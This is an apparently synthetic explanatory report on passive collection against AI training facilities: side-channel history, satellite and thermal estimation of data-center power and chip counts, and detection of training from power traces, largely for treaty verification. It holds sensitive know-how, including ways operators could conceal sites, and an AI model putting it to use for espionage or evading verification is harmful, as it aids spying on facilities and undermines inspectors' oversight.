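# Passive information collection against AI training facilities, and the defences against it

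## What passive collection is and what a training facility gives away

Passive collection is gathering information about a target only by observing or recording it, without altering it or sending it signals. An AI training facility is a data center where thousands of processors work together, often for weeks, to produce one model. It draws electricity, gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and exchanges encrypted traffic with the outside world, all of which can change with the processors' work. Someone who records these changes may learn something about that work without entering the building or breaking into its computers. How much they learn depends on which of these they can record, from how far away, and how much unrelated activity the recording also picks up.

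### Where passive collection begins and ends

Under the usual definition, given in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), an attack is passive if it tries to learn from a system without affecting the system's resources, and active if it tries to alter them. A passive collector mostly records side channels, which are physical or timing by-products of normal operation that carry information about what a machine is doing. The glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists timing, power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and sound as examples, all for cryptographic equipment. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) applies the same idea to the chips that run AI models.

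Intrusion differs from passive collection because the collector puts a device or a program into the target. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* recounts that in 1984 searchers found sixteen bugs inside IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, each of which stored eight key presses and then sent them out in a burst. Active probing means sending energy or messages at the target and studying what comes back. In 1946 a class of schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal. It hung in the ambassador's office until 1952, when somebody found a cavity inside that worked as a microphone only when microwaves from outside the building struck it.

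A covert channel is a hidden link in which something inside the target deliberately transmits. In 1972 Anderson learned to program on an IBM 1401 in Glasgow, where a radio tuned to the machine's clock frequency picked up a whistle that varied with the data, an accidental leak known as a side channel. Then a schoolmate wrote routines that made the computer play a tune through the radio. The tune wasn't secret, but it worked the way a covert channel does, because software shaped the emission on purpose and a listener outside only had to receive it. A defender who measures only accidental leakage will underestimate what an accomplice inside could send.

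Some cases are harder to classify than these examples because they combine passive and active steps. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) retells a case from 1960, when British intelligence had failed to break the French diplomatic cipher and tapped the telex cable running out of the French embassy in London. Behind the enciphered traffic, the scientists noticed a faint second signal, which turned out to be the plaintext leaking through the cipher machine. The listening was passive, but fitting the tap was an active step because somebody had to go to the cable and attach it. It makes sense to judge the two acts separately, because the recording may leave no trace, while a search can find the tap.

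Shared computers raise a similar difficulty. Mohammadi and colleagues count silently observing a processor's cache (its small, fast working memory) as passive. But on a rented machine, the observer has to run a program to do this, and that program takes up some of the cache it measures.

### From field telephones to computer screens

Armies faced this problem in the First World War. Field telephones used a single wire and returned the current through the ground. Anderson writes that by 1915 listeners with valve amplifiers could pick up speech at 100 yards and Morse code at 300.

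The United States discovered such leaks by accident during the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing the 131-B2 mixer, a device that enciphered teletype messages. An oscilloscope elsewhere in the building showed a spike whenever the mixer advanced a step, and the spikes were enough to read the message. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell put engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher center. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext. Jeffrey Friedman's *TEMPEST* (1972), a since-declassified National Security Agency article, gives this account and remarks that few had matched that speed since.

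Bell proposed shielding the machines, filtering their cables and masking their signals with others. The Signal Corps found the modified machine too hot and too awkward to maintain, so it only told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. According to Friedman, everyone then forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it and read plaintext a quarter of a mile down a signal line. A new rule required stations to control 200 feet in every direction or run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would cover one another. The 200 feet was chosen as the largest zone most stations could reasonably control and was not based on measurements.

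The work acquired the cover name TEMPEST, which now stands for the study and control of unintended signals from equipment that handles secrets. It stayed almost entirely secret until 1985, when Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory, published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*. Van Eck showed that a slightly modified ordinary television set could reproduce a computer screen's picture from the screen's radio emissions. None of the terminals tested exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference. In February 1985 his team repeated the demonstration in London with the BBC, working from a van in daylight, and no passer-by questioned them.

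Van Eck found that crowding many terminals together did not hide any of them, because each unit radiated most strongly at its own frequencies, even when two units were of the same type. This is evidence against the old ten-teletype rule. Many processors in one room likewise make a listener's task harder only if their signals overlap.

Such methods seem to have been used rarely. NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s, but Anderson writes that after the Cold War people began to realize that there had usually been nobody listening. The papers leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the main American targets were United Nations missions in New York, and only those of the handful of countries whose computers malware could not reach. This record is somewhat reassuring for an ordinary company, but less so for a facility that aims at Security Level 5, the highest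 of the RAND Corporation's five levels of AI security, because such a facility is also trying to keep its computers out of malware's reach.

### Signal, noise and decibels

Every recording contains the wanted signal and a great deal else. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of everything that masks it, and engineers usually give it in decibels (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

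A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB means that signal and noise are equally strong, 10 dB means that the signal is 10 times stronger, and 20 dB means that it is 100 times stronger. Suppose a device's emission has a ratio of 20 dB at 1 meter. In open air the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, as IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* notes, so at 10 meters the signal is 100 times weaker and the ratio is 0 dB. At 100 meters the ratio is −20 dB, and the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal.

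The same arithmetic is a useful check on the best-known claim in the field, usually sourced to van Eck's paper, that a screen is readable from a kilometer away. Van Eck measured a clear picture at about 50 meters from terminals in plastic cases and about 10 meters from those in metal ones. The kilometer, like the 200 meters given for metal cases, is an estimate extrapolated from shorter distances, though it may well be right. Going from 50 meters to 1,000 is a twentyfold increase in distance, which reduces the received power by a factor of 400, or 26 dB. Van Eck assumes at least 10 dB from a better antenna and up to 3 dB from helpful reflections, which together would extend the range from 50 meters to roughly 220. The rest has to come from the terminals' stronger emissions between the television bands, for which the paper gives no figure.

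A listener can average out random noise if the signal repeats exactly. Averaging 100 repeats improves the signal-to-noise ratio a hundredfold, so the ratio at 100 meters in the example rises from −20 dB back to 0 dB. This doesn't work on a computation that happens only once. Kuhn's experiments concentrated on display signals because a screen redraws the same picture dozens of times a second.

The number of machines also matters, as does whether they act together. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the total for *M* machines is only about √*M* times the fluctuation of one. If the machines fluctuate in step, the total is *M* times as large. For example, if 10,000 processors each vary their power draw by 500 watts, the site's total draw moves by around 50 kilowatts when they vary independently and by 5 megawatts when they vary together.

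### The parts of a facility

The processors are mostly GPUs, chips first designed for graphics that do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. They sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The servers sit in cabinets called racks, and the racks fill halls. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the standard rack for Nvidia's GB200 generation is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data center.

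*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working Meta site in unusual detail. The site has a 150-megawatt supply and about 83,000 GPUs, in five buildings of four halls each. Three main switchboards, rated at around 3 megawatts each, feed each hall. Power then passes through smaller switchboards and panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts to reach the racks. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, which use more than 70% of its power. This helps an observer, because a meter on the rack mostly measures the power used for computation.

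Power passes through a substation, backup batteries and several stages of conversion between the utility line and the chip. In the design sketched in *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the voltage drops from 13.8 kilovolts to about 1 volt. Power can be measured at each stage, but each stage also blurs the signal from the equipment it supplies. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the power supplies hold their input current for one or two mains cycles, so the facility as a whole cannot ramp faster than about 50 milliseconds. A meter at the gate can therefore follow the rhythm of the work but not single operations.

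Nearly all the electricity becomes heat. At most modern sites, a liquid carries the heat from metal plates on the chips to a water circuit, and large outdoor chillers or cooling towers release it into the air. (Meta's site relies on air-cooled racks beside the computing racks.) The outdoor equipment and the rows of backup generators are hard to conceal.

The halls contain two networks. At Meta's site, the back-end network carries traffic between GPUs through three layers of switches, at 800 gigabits per second per GPU. The front-end network has a quarter of that capacity and carries all other traffic. Fibre links connect the racks to each other and the site to the outside world. Back-end traffic normally stays on site unless the operator spreads one training job over several sites.

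### One training step

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them over and over. One training step goes like this. Each processor, or group of processors, takes its own share of the training text. In the forward pass it runs the text through the model and compares the model's predictions with what actually came next. In the backward pass it works out, for every weight, which way and how strongly a small change would affect the error; this list of numbers is the gradient. The processors then exchange their gradients and average them. Finally comes the update, in which every copy of the model makes the same correction. In its simplest form, with *N* groups and a small constant η that sets the size of the correction:

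new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

No member of the cluster can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest one sets the pace. The cluster draws much more power while computing the forward and backward passes than while waiting for the network. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the high-power phase at 55 to 80% of each cycle.

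The sources disagree about what happens to power in the remainder. Jensen and colleagues give a near-instant drop of 80% for Nvidia's H100, which might take a job on 50,000 GPUs from 35 megawatts to 7. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use Ko and Zhu's model, where the average dip in a large training run is only 30% of peak. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike instead of a dip. The dip looks much better supported, because Ardestani and colleagues had to deal with it on a real cluster. Their explanation also accounts for some of the spread in the figures. Power falls only while communication is "exposed", meaning no computation runs alongside it, so software that overlaps the two makes the dip shallower.

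Kimpson and colleagues model the cadence, the rate at which steps repeat, as about one per second, drawn from a range of 0.5 to 1.5 per second. Real loads can fall outside that range. A year of grid measurements by the US utility Dominion, cited in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, showed a data-center cycle of about 0.4 per second, which was at first mistaken for a grid stability fault. In the power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart.

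Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive whenever users send them. The model processes each prompt in a short burst and then produces the answer piece by piece, while the serving software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. Kimpson and colleagues therefore represent inference as broad, irregular noise. They based this on how serving software schedules work and did not measure it in a real facility.

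Training and inference also expose different things. Training moves gradients across the network and changes the weights at every step, so an observer never sees quite the same computation twice. Inference reuses fixed weights, which makes it easier to average repeated measurements, and it brings users' text into the machine.

### What an adversary may want, and from where

The weights are the most valuable target, since whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. They are also by far the largest. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, whereas an encryption key is typically 256 bits. A key may be worth nearly as much if it decrypts a stored copy of the weights or the traffic that carries them. This is the main reason a channel too slow to carry a model can still be dangerous.

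Other secrets are smaller still. An adversary may want the model's architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of its layers, or its training recipe, such as how much text goes into each step and how the work is divided among processors. A rival company or foreign government that knew the size and timing of training runs would know when to expect a new model. An adversary may also want users' text if the facility also serves the public.

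Passive collection could also help inspectors check an international agreement on AI. Kimpson and colleagues propose a passive power meter for this purpose, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the use of satellites, aircraft, power records and ground sensors. A facility that hides the rhythm of its power draw from spies also hides it from these inspectors.

The position of the collector settles much of the rest.

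| Position | What reaches it | What the collector needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit or the air | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, heat | Images, which are on sale |
| Fence line | Sound, vibration, radio emissions that get past the walls | A place nearby to stay |
| Power grid | Total power draw and its rhythm | A meter on the supply, or the utility's records |
| Outside network | Size, timing and direction of encrypted messages | Access to a cable or a carrier |
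| Next rack, in a colocation site where several companies rent space | Sound and radio emissions at close range, effects on a shared power feed | A lease |
| Same machine, as a fellow tenant | Timing and use of shared memory | A cloud account |
| Inside the server | Power and magnetic fields at the chip | Hands on the hardware |

Further down the table, the signals are generally stronger and more detailed, but the collector has to do more that isn't passive to get them. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a probe clamped to a GPU's power cable can work at 10 million cycles per second, while a meter that an outsider could realistically attach and protect from tampering, at the rack or the facility's input, samples about 10 times per second.

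## Satellite images, heat and public records

An outsider can use satellite images to estimate how much electricity a training facility can use and roughly when it starts work. Permits and company statements often supply much of the remaining information. The research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates in a database that began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. An intelligence service is likely to have better images and other sources, so a capable state can probably be at least as accurate as Epoch AI.

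### Finding the site

Epoch's researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news, other databases and social media. When they know only the city or county, they search images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and noticed a large area of newly cleared land. New sites are easier to find when a company reuses a design, and the researchers recognized the buildings there from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

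A data center differs from a warehouse mainly in the equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The signs vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a substation may be inside a building because of the heat.

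It is less clear how well a search would work without a tip. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to such a search, because the buildings can be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about large sites. They cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The two views are compatible, because recognizing a known data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country without getting too many false alarms.

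The 10-megawatt limit comes from cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt facility fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt facility can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and supermarkets also have.

In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application often includes the address, blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Operators have often installed enough generators to power the whole site, so adding up their capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power. However, Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than the whole site would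 need.

Companies disclose a good deal about their facilities themselves, and shielding does not protect against this. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.

### From fans to chips

Once the researchers have found a site, they buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each. At Abilene they saw rows of rectangular units, each with 24 fans, which they took to be air-cooled chillers. Epoch's Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

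A statistical model then gives the cooling capacity of each unit. Epoch fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Two formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

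The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as its memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead of 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch uses 1.74 for the two together. A building with 79 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1 kilowatt would therefore hold about 45,000 of them. Finally, Epoch expresses their combined speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips:

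H100 equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a check on the first part of this chain. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

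144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for a count of fans. But the match confirms the size of the towers, not the power of the servers, because the rule of thumb assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in a tower whatever the servers are doing.

At Omaha, an observer who had only the image and put 210.5 megawatts straight into the first formula would estimate at least 175 megawatts of IT power per building, more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists. Part of the gap may be heat from the chillers' own motors, which the towers also have to remove. Spare towers for hot days and breakdowns could account for much of the rest.

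Estimating computing from power is even less reliable, because no outside observer can see the chips. Epoch infers their type from its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. It assigns 79 megawatts to every building at Google's Omaha site, but estimates that the first holds 40,000 H100 equivalents and the third 111,000, and projects about 400,000 for a fifth that Google has not begun to build. The tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about which generation of Google's chips each building holds or will hold.

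### How far off the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. Where they had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. However, they tuned the model partly on these reference values, so the comparison is not an independent test.

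The researchers estimate more broadly that a figure for IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would be between 71 and 140 in about four cases out of five. For one building at Abilene, they collected six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from their cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

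Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, and the researchers caught the mistake because that was implausibly high for a building of that size. A similar mistake that only doubled the true figure might have gone unnoticed.

The Federation of American Scientists tried the approach on Colossus, the site in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. The substations allowed a narrower estimate. The local utility had said that one of them would supply 150 megawatts, and images later showed a third substation of about the same size, which suggested another 150. The utility's own announcement confirmed this. The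 study was written by someone who had helped annotate the Colossus images for Epoch, so it demonstrates the method more than it independently tests it.

Images can also reveal equipment that permits don't cover, as they did at Colossus. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from an airplane had shown 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

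Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI's computing supply, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and the power they consume. Epoch has since partly answered the objection about power by estimating capacity well enough to rank large sites. But capacity is the most power a site can draw, and a picture of a fan doesn't show how fast it turns or how much power the site is using. The objection about chips still looks right, as the Omaha figures show.

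### Telling when a site is ready

Construction is easier to follow than operation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 meters, which is enough to show when land is cleared and buildings go up. Google Earth's free images are sharper but generally older. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

The clearest demonstration comes from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a data center with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that the foundations were unfinished. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American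 Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. A rival who relied on the first date would have expected the site to open more than a year too early.

Images from this period can also show what the roof later covers. The foundations may show where the rows of racks will go, and an analyst could use this layout to estimate how many racks the hall will hold.

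It is harder to establish when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's opening date for Omaha's third building, June 30, 2026, is an educated guess based on an image from mid-May that showed only minor work left. Spinning fans are better evidence. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves colored fringes in the picture. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* counts two buildings as operational because many of their fans show these fringes and cars stand at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* puts that site's working capacity at zero because only a few fans showed fringes and construction equipment was still there.

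### Heat from above

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, and they work at night. SatVu, a London company that sells thermal images, makes the most ambitious claims for them. In December 2025 it released a 3.5-meter-resolution picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). SatVu says the heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the mine are active. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* also promises investors proof that a site has started up, often days or weeks before any public announcement.

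These are a seller's claims. Running chillers quite plausibly look warmer than idle ones, but SatVu's release doesn't compare the image with meter readings or operator's records, so it doesn't show how reliably an analyst could tell them apart. Rockdale is also an unusually large target. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports a 700-megawatt mine in the town, although SatVu didn't name the facility in its picture. Estimating power use in megawatts from such an image would be harder than spotting activity. An evaporative tower, for example, carries away much of its heat as water vapor and may look fairly cool under a heavy load.

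SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, but this is doubtful because thick cloud blocks infrared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) lists cloud cover among the usual limits of thermal satellites.

The supply of images is growing. The Rockdale picture came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that the replacement began commercial operations in June 2026, and its *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that a third satellite had returned its first pictures by December. SatVu eventually wants to offer 20 passes a day. That would leave more than an hour between images on average,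 which is enough to notice a hall starting up but far too infrequent to follow training steps that repeat about once a second.

Resolution matters because the heat doesn't noticeably warm the neighborhood. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study of 12 data centers near Tokyo that used 13 years of thermal satellite images. The researchers found minimal surface warming at night, when waste heat should stand out most. By day the surface was around 2°C cooler than before, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. An observer therefore needs a camera sharp enough to pick out the cooling equipment itself. A 100-meter pixel from the older Landsat 8 satellite covers as much ground as about 800 of SatVu's pixels.

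Drones can get closer than satellites. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is operating and exactly what type of cooling it has, which was misidentified at Fairwater. Drones and airplanes can also view a building from the side and resolve details of a few centimeters. But they have to enter the airspace, and a state can refuse them entry, which it can't do with satellites.

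### What stays hidden, and what an operator can hide

Even a perfect estimate of a site's size does not show who uses it. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. The owner of the Omaha site is obvious, but Epoch AI still labels as "speculative" its guess that Google DeepMind uses the chips there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They suggest that a site which stays at nearly the same temperature all day may be in constant use, but this would not show whether it was training a model or answering users' requests. An observer would have to examine the site's electricity use to find that out.

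A company could hardly hide the existence of a gigawatt site. The Abilene site had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, and Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment has to be outdoors because so much heat comes from so small a space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes using suppliers' records to look for hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialized components besides its chips.

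A government that controls its own permits and airspace has more ways to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with the power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule it out. They work from an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too. That leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

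Teague and colleagues examined the most exotic hiding place, the seabed. The warming of the water is the heat divided by the amount of water that carries it away:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × width × depth × current speed)

A current of only 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming from a 200-megawatt offshore cluster to 0.3°C, assuming the cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through 10 meters of water. That is within the sea's natural variation, so a thermal satellite would probably miss it. Construction would be much easier to notice, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Repairs would also be a recurring problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected failures interrupted the work about every three hours. The paper concludes that a state would do better to build underground or disguise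 the site as an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and staff attract no attention.

Most operators have the more modest aim of keeping the details of a known site vague. Some designs already do this by accident. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI can't apply its cooling model to it. The group expects such designs to become less viable as racks draw more power. An operator could also put up the roof before marking out the racks, or install more cooling than it needs, as Google seems to have done at Omaha for other reasons. Extra cooling equipment costs money, though, and it doesn't hide what permits and press releases disclose.

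## Power draw at the processor and at the meter

Satellite images can show a site's power capacity, while electricity readings show how much power it is using. If the readings are frequent enough, they may also show whether the site is training a model, because training makes the whole cluster's power draw rise and fall with every step and inference mostly doesn't. There is good evidence for this pattern, but less certainty that an outsider could detect it at a full-sized facility, because the main test of a facility meter used simulated data.

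### Why training has a rhythm

The processors wait for one another in every training step, so their power draw drops at nearly the same moment and the dips add up instead of averaging out.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a US national laboratory's recording of the power drawn by 16 H100 GPUs while they fine-tuned a language model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Together the GPUs repeatedly drew about 11 kilowatts for nearly six seconds, then about 8.6 kilowatts for four and a half. Their power rose and fell nearly in step, so the swing in the total was 96 to 97% of the sum of their individual swings. If the GPUs had varied independently, it would have been only about a quarter of that sum.

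The effect is very small on a single GPU. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, its 370-watt power draw varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of training, because a single processor has no others to wait for.

According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), power in large runs also falls when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. During the high-power part of a training step, power can fluctuate at 5 to 30 cycles per second.

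Inference usually lacks the regular power cycle of training because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. A large service also runs many copies of the model, which answer different users and don't wait for one another. But a company that runs a model over a large batch of stored questions, for example to evaluate it, may produce a cycle much like that of training.

### Following a drifting cadence

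Kimpson and colleagues generated their data from a model with two phases in each step. In simplified form:

length of a step = 1 ÷ [f₀ × g × (1 + ξ)]

power = P_peak in the first phase, about 0.7 × P_peak in the second

Here f₀ is the run's base rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second, and P_peak is the most the run draws above the site's fixed overhead. The first phase, when the processors compute, takes a random 55 to 80% of the step. The term ξ is a random timing error of around 10%, different for every step, and g is a slow drift. The full model also adds noise to both power levels. With f₀ at 0.8 and no timing error or drift, a step lasts 1.25 seconds. If computing takes 64% of the step, the run spends 0.8 seconds at full power and 0.45 seconds at 70% power.

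Kimpson and colleagues added the drift to the model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* because real runs speed up and slow down. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can delay an entire run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. In the model, each step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation from the basic cadence and adds a small random change:

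new g − 1 = 0.98 × (old g − 1) + random change

The obvious method, breaking the recording down into frequencies and looking for a sharp peak, fails when the cadence drifts. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart. If the cadence drifts from 0.8 to 1.0 cycles per second during those five minutes, its energy spreads over about 60 such intervals, and the peak becomes too low to distinguish from the noise.

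The researchers solved this with a tracker, a method that engineers first developed for following faint tones in sonar recordings. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For every piece, it measures the power in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, then takes the natural logarithm of each band's power divided by the median for that piece. The result, *L*, is the band's contrast. The tracker then searches for the path through the 36 pieces, one band in each, that gives the highest score:

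score = (sum of *L* along the path − number of bands jumped) ÷ 36

A path loses one point each time it moves to a neighboring band. Suppose the cadence moves up one band, where it has ten times the median power, and its old band falls back to the median. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a path that follows the cadence gains 2.3 − 1 = 1.3 points over one that stays in the old band. Random noise doesn't produce this gain, because its strongest band jumps around so much that a path following it would lose too many points. The researchers show an inference recording that scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

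They tested the tracker on 200 simulated recordings of a large training run and 200 of inference instead. Both sets included several small training jobs in the background. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker found every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was largest. A search for a fixed peak found 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted even slightly.

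An ordinary meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, detection fell to 32%, because a second contains about one whole cycle and the highs and lows cancel out.

All these figures come from simulated data, and only the training half of the model is based on published measurements. Inference at a real site could be more regular than the model assumes, which would cause more false alarms, or smoother, which would make training easier to spot. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, so an observer who judged every recording separately would get about three false alarms a day.

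A more basic worry is that many real runs may have a cadence outside the range of the search. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of working H100 clusters whose power swings repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The three recorded jobs that Parshall studied had steps of 10 to 16 seconds, so the tracker as tested would not have searched at their basic cadence. This looks fixable, because Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search for slower cadences by using longer pieces. Slower cadences also need fewer readings per second.

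The tracker also can't distinguish training from other loads with a steady cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including inference on requests that arrived in regular waves. Three more elaborate detection rules each misclassified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Hardware can also produce its own cycle. The A100's power controller had one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, within the search range.

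### Readings from a single processor

Studies of single GPUs have the advantage of real measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into one H200, a newer Nvidia GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't encountered before. A classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55%, because 510 of the recordings were of training.

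A single GPU doesn't have to wait to exchange data with others, so the classifier must have relied on something other than the rhythm those waits create in a cluster's power draw. The researchers think it relied mainly on the weight update at the end of each step. The update uses the GPU's memory more heavily than its arithmetic units, so power drops briefly and fluctuates in a different pattern. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, which made the task somewhat easier than for an observer who recorded a random five seconds of a slow run.

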